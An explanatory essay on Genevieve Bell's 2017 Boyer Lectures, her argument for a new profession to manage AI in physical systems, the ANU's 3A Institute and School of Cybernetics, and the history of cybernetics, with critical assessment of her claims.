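# Genevieve Bell's 2017 Boyer Lectures and the case for a new discipline to manage AI

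## Who is Genevieve Bell, and what did her 2017 Boyer Lectures say?

Genevieve Bell is an Australian anthropologist who spent about two decades at the chipmaker Intel before joining the Australian National University (ANU) in 2017. That October she gave the Boyer Lectures, a series of broadcast talks, on what it means to be human, and Australian, in a digital world. In the lectures and in later talks and essays, she argued that people should have more say in where technology is heading, and that AI systems need a new kind of practitioner to manage them. The ANU created an institute, and later a School of Cybernetics, based on that argument.

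The Boyer Lectures are an annual series of talks by a prominent Australian, chosen by the board of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster. The ABC started them in 1959 on the model of the BBC's Reith Lectures and later named them after Richard Boyer, the chairman who had first suggested them. In Australian Book Review's *Boyer Lectures*, a critic found the talks often of only passing or introductory interest, and thought that few lecturers had matched W.E.H. Stanner, who spoke in 1968 about relations with Indigenous Australians. The same critic was baffled by the choice of Rupert Murdoch in 2008. Murdoch was optimistic about technology and globalisation, and Bell covered some of the same ground in 2017 with more doubt.

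Bell, the daughter of an anthropologist, spent much of her childhood around fieldwork in Aboriginal communities in central and northern Australia. She took a doctorate in cultural anthropology at Stanford in 1998 and expected to become a professor, but went to Intel instead. In a 2017 conference talk, Web Directions' *Artificial Intelligence*, she said an engineer she had met in a bar rang Bay Area anthropology departments asking for a redheaded Australian, then bought her lunch, which led to the job. According to a Web Directions summary of an earlier talk, Intel asked her to find out what all women wanted and what everyone outside America wanted. In practice, she explained people outside the company to its staff.

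People inside Intel did not always listen to Bell. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector*, a talk to Canberra public servants, Bell (2018) recalled returning from Tokyo in 2003, where the phone company DoCoMo already sold location-based dating, shopping and mapping services. When she and her colleagues told Intel's senior leaders that this might be the future, the leaders put it down to Japanese oddity.

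Bell spent her last five years at Intel as its chief futurist. She joined the ANU in February 2017, and the university launched the 3A Institute under her direction that September, a month before the lectures. She kept ties with Intel while running the institute, and Policy Forum's *Genevieve Bell* lists her as a vice president and senior fellow of the company in that period.

The institute studied cyber-physical systems, in which computing senses and acts on the physical world. In a driverless mine truck, for example, sensors detect the road, software sets a speed and direction, the motor and brakes carry out the decision, and the sensors detect the result, so the loop repeats. A lift that selects its stops automatically is a simpler example. Unlike an error in a spreadsheet, an error in either system can move something heavy. In *Touching the future*, a 2021 essay, Bell places AI in the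 electrical grid, railway lines, mine sites, lift shafts and food supply chains, and notes that such systems also consume energy. She had told the public servants that AI was like the steam engine, and that people were neglecting to talk about the trains and boats it would drive. In a CIO interview, *The anthropologist asking critical questions around AI*, she asked what the equivalent of an L plate, the sign that learner drivers in Australia must display, would be for a driverless car.

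### The four lectures

The series was titled "Fast, smart and connected". The ABC's *Boyer Lectures* listing dates the podcast of the first lecture, "Where it all began", to 2 October 2017. In it, Bell explained why she had come home after decades in Silicon Valley and explored Australia's part in building the digital world. The publisher of the CD edition quotes her in *The Boyer Lectures 2017* as saying that Australians had been "active creators" of that world and "not just passive by-standers".

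History supports Bell's claim that Australians helped to make the digital world. In the late 1940s Trevor Pearcey and Maston Beard led a group in Sydney that built the CSIR Mark I, a stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in memory alongside its data, as nearly every computer since has done. The group worked largely independently of the British and American teams, and the machine ran its first program in November 1949. CSIROpedia's *Trevor Pearcey* ranks it as almost certainly the fourth such machine in the world, and the University of Melbourne's *CSIRAC* ranks it fifth. It moved to Melbourne in 1955 and served scientists, engineers and businesses there until 1964. But Pearcey regretted that Australia did not capitalise on the early start, and the history is much weaker support for the idea that Australians can easily play such a part again.

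In "Dealing lightning with both hands", which followed on 3 October, Bell looked at how personal computers and the internet had reshaped people's lives, and at the possibilities people had imagined for themselves and each other. *Touching the future* goes back to the origins of both technologies. It describes the ninety-minute demonstration in San Francisco in 1968 at which the engineer Doug Engelbart showed almost a thousand people word processing, hypertext, windows and a mouse. It also describes the first attempt, a year later, to log in from one Californian computer to another, which crashed at the letter G. Engelbart's purpose matters to Bell as much as his inventions do. He wanted computers to augment human intelligence and collaboration, and was less interested in building an artificial intelligence. On this reading, the personal computer came out of one man's view of how people ought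 to work together, and might have been a different machine if that view had been different.

The third lecture, "All technology has a history (and a country)", was released on 4 October. Bell took the origin stories of the typewriter, the robot and electricity and asked how they might equip people to invent the future. She argued that new technologies change life, but rarely in the ways people anticipate. An example comes from the earlier talk that Web Directions summarised, in which she showed a 1950s picture of a family playing a board game in a self-driving car. The car was a reasonable guess, but the forecast was wrong about the family, with the father wearing a tie for the drive, because the social context had changed along with the machines.

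Bell's 2017 conference talk gives an idea of how she connects a technology with a place, the "country" of the title. According to Web Directions, she approached AI with the questions an anthropologist would ask a person, starting with its name. Americans coined the name in 1956, after the war, when "artificial" was a compliment. She joked that anyone naming the field now would call it bespoke or organic.

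Bell gave the last lecture, "How to build our digital future", before an audience at the ABC's Ultimo studios in Sydney on 21 October. It ran for an hour, about twice the length of the others, and included questions from Eva Cox, a sociologist and former Boyer lecturer, and Lucy Turnbull, chief commissioner of the Greater Sydney Commission, a planning body. The podcast appeared the next day, and the ABC also broadcast the lecture on national television. In it, Bell set out her proposal for Australia's digital future and asked how to build a world around people's best impulses and not their worst. The proposal was closely linked to the case for a new profession from the beginning, and the ANU files the live lecture under the 3A Institute, whose stated aim was to build "a new applied science" for a data-driven economy.

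### The claims and the evidence for them

According to the ANU's research record, Bell's *Fast, smart and connected* (2017) draws on secondary sources, interviews with computing pioneers, recordings contributed by the public, and "auto-ethnographic" reflections, in which an anthropologist treats her own experience as field data.

Bell, following the American anthropologist James Spradley, describes the semi-structured interview as a way to uncover how a person makes sense of their world. An interview with a pioneer is therefore good evidence of what the pioneer was trying to do, but poorer evidence of why the machine succeeded or how it affected people who never met its inventor. On 19 October the ABC released six and a half minutes of listeners' hopes and fears about technology. Because these listeners chose to respond, the recordings can show the range of opinion but not how common any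 opinion is. Bell's own experience gave her a view of product decisions that few academics have had, though it is one person's view, mostly of one company.

The three origin stories show that expectations about technology can go badly wrong, but they don't establish that technologies rarely change life as people expect. A historian who looks for surprises will find them, and forecasts that came true on schedule are less interesting to write about. A proper test would take predictions written down in advance and count how many came true. The claim still seems plausible, and Bell's argument would probably work just as well with a weaker version, that expectations fail often enough that nobody should plan on them.

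A harder problem is that the claim is difficult to reconcile with the fourth lecture's plan for the nation's digital future. If people seldom foresee what a technology will do, that plan could fail for the same reason. Bell's later remarks suggest a reply. She writes in *Touching the future* that history may not provide answers but should let people ask better questions. *Genevieve Bell on our tech future* (Nally, 2018) reports that she told an audience at a government agency that she was offering a conversation and "not a set of predictions". This position is consistent and modest, but it also makes the programme difficult to judge as right or wrong.

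The second large claim is that technologies carry the values of the places that make them. Her colleague Ellen Broad quotes Bell in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Reimagining the Design Week keynote for a COVID era* (2021), where Bell calls algorithms "manifestations of cultural values and cultural logics" that arise in very particular places. Bell gave her fullest examples in the talk to public servants five months after the lectures. In the first, the founder of an American dating site believed that men only like women shorter than themselves and wrote that belief into his matching rule. He learned that this was not true of all men when one who liked taller women sued. In the second, Google's photo-labelling tool labelled Black people's faces as gorillas. Bell attributes this to a photo collection with too few Black faces, and to testers who saw their own faces in the tool and did not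 notice who was missing.

Both examples show that makers' assumptions and blind spots get into their products, but neither quite shows that a *country's* values do. The dating-site founder's belief was his own, and the man who sued him was American too. Bell comes closer to the national point when she asks whose data trained a tool that an Australian agency buys from overseas, and whether the rules inside it fit Australian values or even Australian law. These are practical questions that an agency can put to a supplier. But building a tool locally doesn't settle whose values go into it. Another of Bell's examples is a tool that sets salaries using past pay data, which would freeze women's pay at between 70 and 80 cents on the dollar. An Australian team could build that tool from Australian records and still embed a pay gap that many Australians want to be rid of.

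The third claim follows from the second. Bell asked whether Australians wanted to be Australian in the new data-driven world or "just another colony of some transnational, commercial empire", but she added at once that the choice was not that simple, nor should it be. She also conceded that Australians were in the middle of a robust debate about what their values were. She concluded only that they might want to embody their own values in the digital world around them. Bell (2018) took the colonial theme further in *Decolonising Artificial Intelligence?*, using decolonisation to critique the research agenda that AI's founders had set in 1956.

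The passage gives Australia a reason to want a choice, but little support for the claim that it can have one. Whether a mid-sized country can choose depends on money, computing power and skilled people, and a history of computing cannot settle that. It is also somewhat ironic that Bell warned about transnational commercial empires while serving as an Intel vice president, although one could equally say that she knew the subject from the inside.

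### How people responded

In its record, the ANU credits the scale and prestige of the series with "widespread intellectual impact and discussion". This is not strong evidence, because the university is writing about its own professor and gives no figures. Broad's recollection is more informative because it is partly unflattering, though she worked at Bell's school when she wrote it and is hardly neutral. She says that in 2017 "Australian values" did not strike her as the main thing to take from the lecture. She thought of the passage again in 2020, when closed borders and broken supply chains made people ask what Australian resilience would consist of. She then built a keynote for Melbourne Design Week around models for AI that start from Australia.

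A more philosophical reply in The Conversation (2017) argues that technology is what humans *are*. According to the article, public debate swings between enthusiasts such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to carry humanity past death and ignorance, and pessimists who expect technology to enslave or destroy humanity. Both sides treat technology as something humans have or do. Yet human ancestors were making stone tools and cooking with fire before they were human, and researchers have linked cooking to the growth of the brain. The article also draws on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who see cognition as the range of interactions by which a living being furthers its success. In humans, the article argues, that range is fundamentally technological. The same technological ability that let the species succeed now threatens it, through nuclear weapons, climate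 change and perhaps AI. The article concludes that the useful question is how to be a responsible and mature technological being, without denying human nature by rejecting technology or ignoring well-founded fears by worshipping it.

The article ends by quoting Bell's hope that people can "shape a world in which we might all want to live". It contests none of her three claims and reads more as a companion to the lectures than a rebuttal. But it moves the question from the nation to the species, which loses much of what was distinctive in Bell's version. The idea that all humans are technological beings cannot help an Australian department decide whether to buy an American algorithm. With Bell's narrower question, the department could at least ask who made the algorithm, where, and on what assumptions.

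## Why did Bell think AI needed a new discipline?

To find out who made an algorithm, and on what assumptions, a government department needs someone who knows how to ask. Bell thought that no existing profession trained such people and that a university should set about creating one. She never laid the case out formally, but her talks and essays between 2017 and 2020 contain an argument with roughly these steps:

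1. AI is moving off screens and into physical systems, and will do so at large scale.
2. Managing those systems takes technical, human and ecological knowledge together, and no existing field combines them.
3. Earlier technologies produced new professions as they spread, as programmable computers produced software engineers.
4. Acting before a technology spreads can prevent some of the harm it would otherwise do.
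5. So people should create a new profession for AI deliberately, and start now.

Bell's argument depends largely on the point about timing, because the history alone would be an equally good reason to wait for the profession to appear by itself.

Bell's claim that AI is moving into machines is the easiest to accept. In a 2018 article for the bank Westpac, she wrote that computers had done what people told them for sixty years, but that the next ones would sometimes act without immediate human control. In *Why we need a cybernetic future*, an essay for engineers, Bell (2020) focused on the period before any singularity, when AI is good enough to go into a great many machines and makes imperfect decisions that affect people's lives.

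She offers less support for her claim that existing fields fall short. In the same essay she describes lawyers regulating technologies they don't understand, programmers writing algorithms without knowing how the machine will respond, and engineers putting driverless vehicles on roads without understanding the politics of transport. She gives no cases or figures to back up these examples, and teaching the lawyers some computing or the engineers some politics could address them. Bell wanted more than that. In *Digital anthropology*, a 2020 UX Podcast interview, she said the aim was not to make more computer scientists or different engineers. The new practitioners would need a shared core of knowledge that joined a system's technical components to its social, ecological and regulatory ones.

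### The professions that came before

Computerworld's *What is it going to feel like when technology is making decisions* gives a short version of Bell's historical analogy: there are electrical engineers and computer engineers, so what is next? She gave a longer version in a lecture at the ANU in September 2017, which Tom Worthington, who teaches professional ethics, summarised on his blog, Higher Education Whisperer. Bell started with engineering becoming a profession in Paris around the time of the French Revolution, then followed it to Constantinople and Britain. She described engineers as people who manage systems and whom the state certifies and licenses. She then moved to Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, to the creation of AI as a discipline, and to SILLIAC, an Australian computer of the 1950s, which led her to ask how to combine theory with practice. Worthington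 admits that he lost the thread around Wharton, but Bell's point was presumably that in each case an institution turned a loose practice into something people could teach.

Wharton is probably the best evidence that someone can design a profession. An industrialist paid for it in 1881 so that a university would teach business, which hardly any did. Software engineering also began partly by design. The organisers of a 1968 NATO conference chose the name as a provocation, because programmers did not then work as engineers do. But people had been running railroads and steelworks long before Wharton opened, and writing programs for about two decades before the conference, so the founders were organising people who already had jobs. In the 2020 essay, Bell describes engineering as a body of knowledge that "grew up" around the need to keep people safe, which sounds more like emergence than design.

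The railways, her favourite case, also fit the analogy imperfectly. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers dates from 1818, twelve years before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, so the railways inherited civil engineers from the canals and roads. Mechanical engineers did form their own institution in 1847, with the railway builder George Stephenson as its first president. The railways therefore expanded one existing profession and helped to create another. The telephone and television did neither, since electrical engineers largely absorbed them. We can't learn much about AI from a list of technologies that produced professions unless we also count the ones that didn't.

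On this evidence, a state or a university can speed up and shape a profession for which there is already work. The history has no clear case of a profession created before its jobs existed. Bell seems to have seen this difficulty. She told UX Podcast that part of the task was to make people aware that they needed such practitioners, and that the effort was a messy experiment that would not go as she intended. Licensing, which she raised in her 2017 lecture, can create demand because somebody has to hire a licensed engineer where the law requires one. A university cannot do this by awarding degrees.

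Bell (2020), in *The 4th Industrial Revolution*, argues that acting before AI-powered systems spread could avoid some of the damage that earlier technologies did. In the podcast interview, she uses steam engines as an example. Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines and sat on top of a supply of coal, so it didn't need to be economical. Bell suggests that if someone had warned James Watt and Stephenson that engines might be very successful, they might have built them to burn less fuel and make less smoke. She also describes how railways changed timekeeping. English towns set their clocks by the sun, but trains sharing a track needed a common time. The railway companies created one, and Parliament made it the legal standard in 1880. Bell doubts that Stephenson could have imagined this, but thinks someone else in the system might have.

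The example of smoke supports Bell's argument better than the example of standard time. Anyone standing near an early engine could see the smoke, and a practitioner with some influence could have pressed for a cleaner design. It is much less clear who would have foreseen standard time, or what they should have done about it. The argument for starting early is strongest for harms that are already visible on a small scale.

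### What anthropology adds

Bell's new profession would draw on computer science, law, psychology and her own field, anthropology. Anthropologists spend long periods with people where they live and work, observing what they do with a technology as well as what they say about it. This method is awkward to apply to AI. In the 2017 conference talk transcribed by Web Directions, Bell said that she could spend time with the people who build AI or the people who encounter it, but that this would not scale.

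Bell fell back on interviewing, using Spradley's three kinds of question. Descriptive questions ask people to describe their world in their own words, structural questions bring out how they organise it, and contrast questions ask why they differ from other people. One descriptive question she put to AI was who had raised it. Her answer was the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 and the psychologist who influenced them, B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour through conditioning and worked with rats and pigeons. Bell argues that the Dartmouth group needed a theory of thinking that a machine could copy, so they took Skinner's and left out the messier psychology of Freud and others.

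The part about Skinner is doubtful. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who both took part at Dartmouth, wrote programs that modelled reasoning as steps inside the mind, and Skinner wanted psychologists to stop theorising about such steps. The question was still worth asking, since the founders favoured one picture of intelligence that had little room for emotion or the unconscious.

A more modest example shows the method at its best. A colleague at an Australian scientific organisation told Bell that its forty years of fish photographs were biased. The organisation had collected them by sending people, often graduate students, off the back of a boat with a camera. They went only in daylight and fair weather, so the collection had no pictures taken at night or in storms. Nobody had intended this, and the pictures alone would not have revealed it. A good statistician would also have asked how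 the sample was collected, but anthropologists habitually ask such questions about everything, including the people who commissioned the data.

### The six questions

The 3A Institute took its name from three questions, about autonomy, agency and assurance. Bell later added interfaces, indicators and intentionality, and presented all of them in a TED talk, Bell (2020), in *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI*. In outline:

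| Question | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the system acts without a person's command |
| Agency | What the system may do, within what limits, and who can override it |
| Assurance | How people can know that it is safe, secure, lawful and explicable, and who is liable if it is not |
| Interfaces | How people and the system deal with each other, and how machines deal with other machines |
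| Indicators | Which measures would show that it is working well, beyond productivity and efficiency |
| Intentionality | What the system is for, who decided that, and what kind of world it helps to build |

One of Bell's favourite examples is the smart lift, which she described on the Seriously Social podcast in 2020. These lifts, found in newer high-rise buildings, have buttons in the lobby but none in the carriage. The software tracks how everyone in the building moves over time. It learns, for example, that people on one floor go out for coffee at 11:30, and has a lift waiting before anyone calls it. This saves energy and keeps people moving.

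Bell used a lift in Bligh Street to illustrate partial autonomy, according to Video Highlight's summary of her TED talk. The lift moves before anyone presses a button, but it controls only which car to send and where to park it. Describing autonomy as partial is more useful than asking whether a system is autonomous, because someone then has to list which decisions people have handed over.

Agency concerns what a system is allowed to do. A lift that can open at every floor may not be allowed to do so after hours, or during a fire, when firefighters take over with a key. Somebody set those limits, and a building manager ought to know who can change them.

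Lift inspectors already check brakes and doors, but the prediction software poses a new problem for assurance. If it keeps learning after the inspection, the certificate describes a system that has since changed. The lift also keeps a record of people's movements, which raises the question of who is liable if that record leaks. Another question is whether anyone can explain to a tenant why her floor always waits longest.

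The missing buttons are an interface problem. A passenger who changes her mind after the doors close has nothing to press, and a blind visitor has to find the panel in the lobby and then the right car. The operator's indicators will probably be average waiting time and energy use. Both could improve while people on a quiet floor wait longer, because the software sends cars where it predicts a crowd.

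Intentionality concerns who wanted a lift that predicts people, and why. An owner might buy the system to cut the electricity bill, and an employer might buy the same one to learn when staff arrive. A visitor in the lobby could not tell which of them had bought it.

For the lift, interfaces and indicators seem the most useful to consider, because they reveal passengers whom an engineer looking at averages would miss. Autonomy matters less, since a bad prediction mostly just makes someone wait. For a driverless mine truck, autonomy would probably matter more than interfaces and indicators, because the mine has no public to serve and a heavy vehicle that moves without a command can kill someone. Vehicles also have a harder interface problem. A computer in trouble may need a human to take over within microseconds, but people take far longer to turn their attention to anything. Bell raised this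 problem with the Canberra public servants in March 2018, just after a car in autonomous mode had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

### Could existing fields do the job?

Many people were working on these systems before Bell proposed a profession for them. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts that the US National Science Foundation started a large research programme on cyber-physical systems in 2006. The engineer Edward A. Lee holds that combining computation with physical processes creates a new engineering discipline with its own models and methods, according to *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024). Lee's discipline is technical, though, and Bell could fairly reply that it leaves out the people who use the systems.

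Other fields cover more of the human side. Safety engineers deal with assurance, human-computer interaction specialists work on interfaces, and scholars of technology and society have long asked whose purposes a machine serves. Systems engineers are supposed to put the parts together. These fields have also moved towards AI. SERC's *Archimedes Workshop 2024 Report* (2026) records that systems engineers devoted a day of talks to trustworthy AI, including one on AI-based cyber-physical systems. *INSYTE*, by Porter, Calinescu and Lim, offers a framework for classifying systems from traditional to agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Calinescu works at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

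The claim that no existing field covers the ground is true only of individual fields. Together, they cover most of the six questions, though perhaps ecology least well. Bell's case then rests on the need for one person to combine their knowledge, but a team with a good coordinator might do that as well. The hosts of UX Podcast came close to this objection after interviewing her, when they recalled designer Dan Saffer's view that user experience design by itself is little more than coordination between disciplines.

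A coordinator who doesn't understand the parts of a system may not notice when two specialists have each left something to the other, which supports Bell's case. But someone who studies everything will know less about brakes than a brake engineer. Which matters more depends on whether AI systems fail mainly because of weak parts or because of gaps between them. Bell offers no evidence on this, though it matters more to her argument than the history of railways does.

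Worthington objected more bluntly that none of the three founding questions, which he heard in 2017, was new. Machines have acted on their own for decades, he wrote, and autonomous weapons have existed for more than a hundred years. The law also has long experience of treating companies as persons. Agency looked to him like autonomy under another name. His example was the Commonwealth Bank, which was then accused of some 54,000 breaches of money-laundering law involving its cash machines. He asked who is responsible, given that the bank is not a person and machines handled the cash. Engineers have always had to work out whether a thing is safe, he argued, although he granted that AI makes this harder.

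The best reply is that the questions are old but the old answers no longer work. An engineer can examine the one fixed rule that a sea mine follows, but a system that learns from data may have no rule that anyone wrote down, and it may behave differently next month. Worthington's own example also shows a difference between autonomy and agency. The machine has autonomy because it accepts cash without a teller, while its agency concerns how much it may accept and whom it must alert. One would look to those rules to find the person responsible. More recent work supports treating autonomy as something people decide. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates autonomy from capability and defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

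This reply justifies asking the questions, but it gives little reason to create a new profession. If AI makes an old problem harder, the obvious remedy is to train software and safety engineers better, and Worthington was already asking his students the safety question.

### Two similar proposals

The Berkeley computer scientist Michael Jordan also saw a need for a new discipline. In the spring of 2018, several months after the 3A Institute opened, he published an essay arguing that the AI revolution hadn't happened yet and calling for a human-centred engineering discipline. Like Bell, he compared the discipline he wanted with civil engineering. The Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, publicised the essay that May and added that AI doing people's work would still need regular human checks. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*,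 singled out Jordan's demand that systems "should be built to work as claimed".

Jordan's demand is narrower than Bell's and easier to check. An engineer can test whether a diagnostic tool is as accurate as its maker claims, and Jordan, a statistician as well as a computer scientist, wanted principles for building tools that pass such tests. He would have started from computing and statistics and brought in the social sciences, while Bell would start from the system in its setting and also ask whether anyone should have wanted the tool. Two people with such different backgrounds used the same analogy within a year of each other, which is some evidence of a real gap, though it doesn't settle what should fill it.

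*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a science, whereas Bell and Jordan wanted a kind of engineering. Its 23 authors, from computing, economics, biology and several other fields, suggested studying AI systems as biologists study animals. Researchers would ask what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the system acquired it, what function it serves, and how past environments and human choices shaped it. The paper's diagnosis resembles Bell's, in that the people who study machines are mostly the people who built them and seldom have training in experiments on behaviour, while behavioural scientists seldom know enough about the algorithms. But the paper also offers methods, including randomised experiments and population statistics, and questions that data can answer, such as how a driverless car divides risk between its passengers and pedestrians. A researcher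 could, for example, vary the lift's software at random and measure who waits longer.

Rahwan was also more modest about having founded a field. He told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he and his colleagues had labelled one more than invented it, and that a name helps to make such work legitimate. Researchers have kept using the idea. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) bases a chapter on it, and *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) presents a similar approach as a new paradigm with a different name. It probably helped that nobody needed a new degree or job title to take part, whereas Bell's profession required both. It probably also helped that researchers can study a language model's behaviour even when it controls no machinery, whereas Bell had defined her profession around physical systems.

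### What the questions leave open

The six questions guide an inquiry, but they provide no test or measure of safety. A team could answer all of them thoughtfully and still build a dangerous lift. The questions don't set a limit on failures per million trips, or a rule for what to do when saving energy makes wheelchair users wait longer. If two teams gave opposite answers about the same lift, nobody could tell from the questions which team was right.

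Bell gave the public servants an example of a safety indicator used as a firm requirement. As she described them, German guidelines barred driverless vehicles from the roads until they met a particular indicator of safety, which concerned pedestrians rather than drivers. She also pointed out on the Seriously Social podcast that existing car safety rules still apply to cars that drive themselves.

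Bell deliberately left her own questions open. In her TED talk, according to Video Highlight, she treated framing questions as being as important as solving problems. That is reasonable for a curriculum, since a fixed test written for lifts would be little use for trucks. But an inspector who has to pass or fail a lift would still need a safety engineer's tests.

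## Why did the new discipline come to be called cybernetics?

The ANU tried three names for the new discipline in about four years. When the 3A Institute opened in 2017, Bell hoped to create a "new applied science" within five years, according to The Canberra Times' *Australian National University announces artificial intelligence expansion*. A job advertisement that December, which Worthington quoted in *Join Genevieve Bell's 3A Institute of AI at ANU* (2017), used the same phrase. In 2018, iTnews' *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute* still described the discipline as a "new field of applied science".

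The first sixteen master's students began in February 2019 with a course called Fundamentals of a New Applied Science I. Worthington, who was at the opening, wrote in *New Applied Science of Cyber-physical Systems* (2019) that people rarely try to invent a discipline while teaching it, and even more rarely succeed. He suggested that the institute study earlier attempts. Griffith University in Queensland started environmental studies in the 1970s before anyone had settled what the field was, and still teaches it. The Bauhaus, the German design school, struggled more, with internal conflict and outside pressure.

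By early 2020 the institute was instead promising a "new branch of engineering". Bell called this its guiding rule when she welcomed that year's students on 21 February, according to ANU School of Cybernetics' *Journey to a New Branch of Engineering* (2020). Katherine Daniell, the institute's research lead, gave the fullest account of the phrase in *Building a new branch of engineering* (2020), where she compared ways of combining disciplines to food. In a salad the ingredients stay separate, and in a casserole some of them dissolve into the sauce, but nobody can turn a cake back into flour and eggs. The institute wanted its disciplines to combine as fully as the ingredients of a cake. Daniell conceded that its teachers were still at the salad or casserole stage, each contributing a discipline, and she hoped that the students would combine them fully. She also admitted that the result might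 be "just another turn of system science".

"Cybernetics" came into use alongside the engineering label. GitHub's *So, you're thinking about applying for the 2020 Master of Applied Cybernetics* shows that the degree had its title by September 2019. ANU's *Graduate Diploma of Applied Cybernetics* had the new name but still required a course with the older one, Fundamentals of a New Applied Science. This is HCD's January 2020 podcast, *Anthropology, cybernetics, and establishing a new branch of engineering at ANU*, uses both newer names. The School of Cybernetics followed in January 2021, with the 3A Institute inside it. The course names changed later. ANU's *Master of Applied Cybernetics* for 2021 lists "Framing Questions about Cyber-physical Systems", which ANU had changed to "Cybernetic Systems" by 2024.

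Even then, the School used the name cybernetics for itself, its degree and its way of thinking, but not for the new profession. Its description of itself, reposted in Australasian Dance Collective's *Australian National University School of Cybernetics*, says "We don't know what this new type of engineering will be called yet". Bell later simplified the history slightly. In ATSE's *Systems thinking, thinking systems, and the potential of empty spaces*, written in 2022 for Australia's engineering academy, she says the aim in 2017 was a new branch of engineering, although the documents from that year call it an applied science.

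The three names imply different kinds of field. An applied science produces knowledge that other people can use. A branch of engineering trains people who build things and take responsibility for them, which suits Bell's comparison with the railways. Cybernetics already has a history, a literature and famous founders, some of them anthropologists. That is useful to a young institute, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no existing field would do. If an earlier field had already brought together the study of machines, people and their surroundings, the ANU was reviving that field and had to explain why it had faded.

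Bell gave two main reasons for reviving cybernetics. In *After the Pandemic*, a lecture to public servants, Bell (2021) said that COVID-19 had exposed systems that people normally ignore, from supply chains to vaccine distribution, because they stopped working, and that cybernetics offered a way to think about them. This can't be the original reason, since the degree had its title before the pandemic. The other reason is probably older. In her 2020 essay for engineers, Bell argued that the founders of AI had narrowed a better conversation. She quoted Mary Catherine Bateson, whose parents took part in that conversation, and who regretted that "we chose marketable gadgets in preference to a deeper understanding of the world".

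### What cybernetics is

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener defined cybernetics as the scientific study of control and communication in the animal and the machine. He took the word from the Greek for "helmsman". Bell dates the coinage to 1946, but Wiener's 1948 book dates it to the summer of 1947.

The central idea is feedback, in which a system's output becomes part of its next input. Suppose a helmsman wants to sail due east and the wind pushes the bow ten degrees to the south. She sees the error and steers north. If each correction removes half of the remaining error, the boat is off course by ten degrees, then five, then two and a half, and it settles. If she instead turns 25 degrees to correct an error of ten, she ends up fifteen degrees off to the north. If she corrects in the same proportion again, she ends up 22.5 degrees off to the south, and the swings keep getting wider.

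If each correction is *k* times the error, the next error is (1 − *k*) times the last one. The boat settles when *k* is between 0 and 2, but swings more and more widely when *k* is above 2. So a person can have the right goal, accurate information and a working rudder, and still lose control by reacting too strongly. Wiener and his colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing back and forth as they reach for something. This is why Wiener could cover both animals and machines in one definition.

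Cyberneticians also spoke of circular causality. The rudder changes the boat's heading, and the helmsman sees the heading and adjusts the rudder, so each affects the other. Bell used the boat too when an audience member asked about cybernetics in 2023. In her version, the boat is the technology, the steering is the human action, and the water is the place where it happens. Her reading is broader than an engineer would need, because she wants to know how the boat affects the water, while in the calculation above the wind and water only disturb the boat.

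Wiener's ideas developed alongside the Macy Conferences, ten small meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded between 1946 and 1953. Mathematicians, physicists, psychiatrists and anthropologists discussed computation, memory, child development and whether octopuses are conscious. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who took part, later said it was the most interesting conference she had ever been in, "because nobody knew how to manage this thing yet".

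In the 2020 essay, Bell says that Mead and her then husband, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, "created and curated" the meetings in collaboration with Wiener. This probably gives Mead and Bateson too much credit, since Pangaro (2020), in slides for a talk in Delft, says that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch organised the meetings, and McCulloch did chair them. Bell's later wording, "curated in part", is safer. Bell uses the meetings as a precedent for putting anthropologists near the centre of technology, so their role in the meetings matters, and Mead remembered "a small group of us anthropologists" among the physical scientists.

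### "Touching the future"

Bell's best-known version of this history is her 2021 essay for the literary quarterly Griffith Review. It starts from the idea that people build the future every day and should think less about individual technologies and more about the systems around them. Bell then turns to a 1956 photograph of seven young white men on a lawn at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Four of them, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, had organised the summer project that gave AI its name.

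The Dartmouth proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group planned to work out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Bell objects mainly that the plan left out people, culture and the world in which these machines would operate. She finds this startling because the Macy participants, some of whom were also in the Dartmouth group, had worried about exactly these things with the atomic bomb in mind.

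She then looks for other models. The first is Cybernetic Serendipity, an exhibition that the curator Jasia Reichardt opened at London's Institute of Contemporary Arts in 1968 after three years of work. It had 325 participants and as many as 60,000 visitors, who could see a drawing robot and an elephant-shaped demonstration computer, and hear computer-generated music. Bell's favourite work is *Return to Square*, a print by a Japanese collective called the Computer Technique Group. Two of its members used the programming language Fortran to turn a square gradually into a woman's profile and back again. In its manifesto, the group said it would neither praise nor criticise machine civilisation, and would stop the computer from "serving established power".

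The exhibition shows that people could imagine computers as something other than artificial minds, but its contrast with Dartmouth is less clear. Bell complains that AI "was all about business from its very beginnings", yet the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity, paid for Dartmouth, while IBM and the US State Department helped to fund the exhibition, and Boeing and a US Air Force laboratory took part in it.

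Bell's other, much older model is the Brewarrina fish traps, known as Ngunnhu, on the Barwon River in northern New South Wales, which she visited in December 2018. Generations of Aboriginal people built and maintained long curves of stone that catch fish at different river heights, and pens that keep the fish alive in cool running water. The Ngemba people are the traditional owners, and several nations gathered at the traps for ceremony and exchange. Settlers took many of the stones for buildings or cleared them to make way for paddle steamers. For Bell, the main achievement is the system that kept the traps going, which needed knowledge of water and fish and a commitment to pass on both the knowledge and the work.

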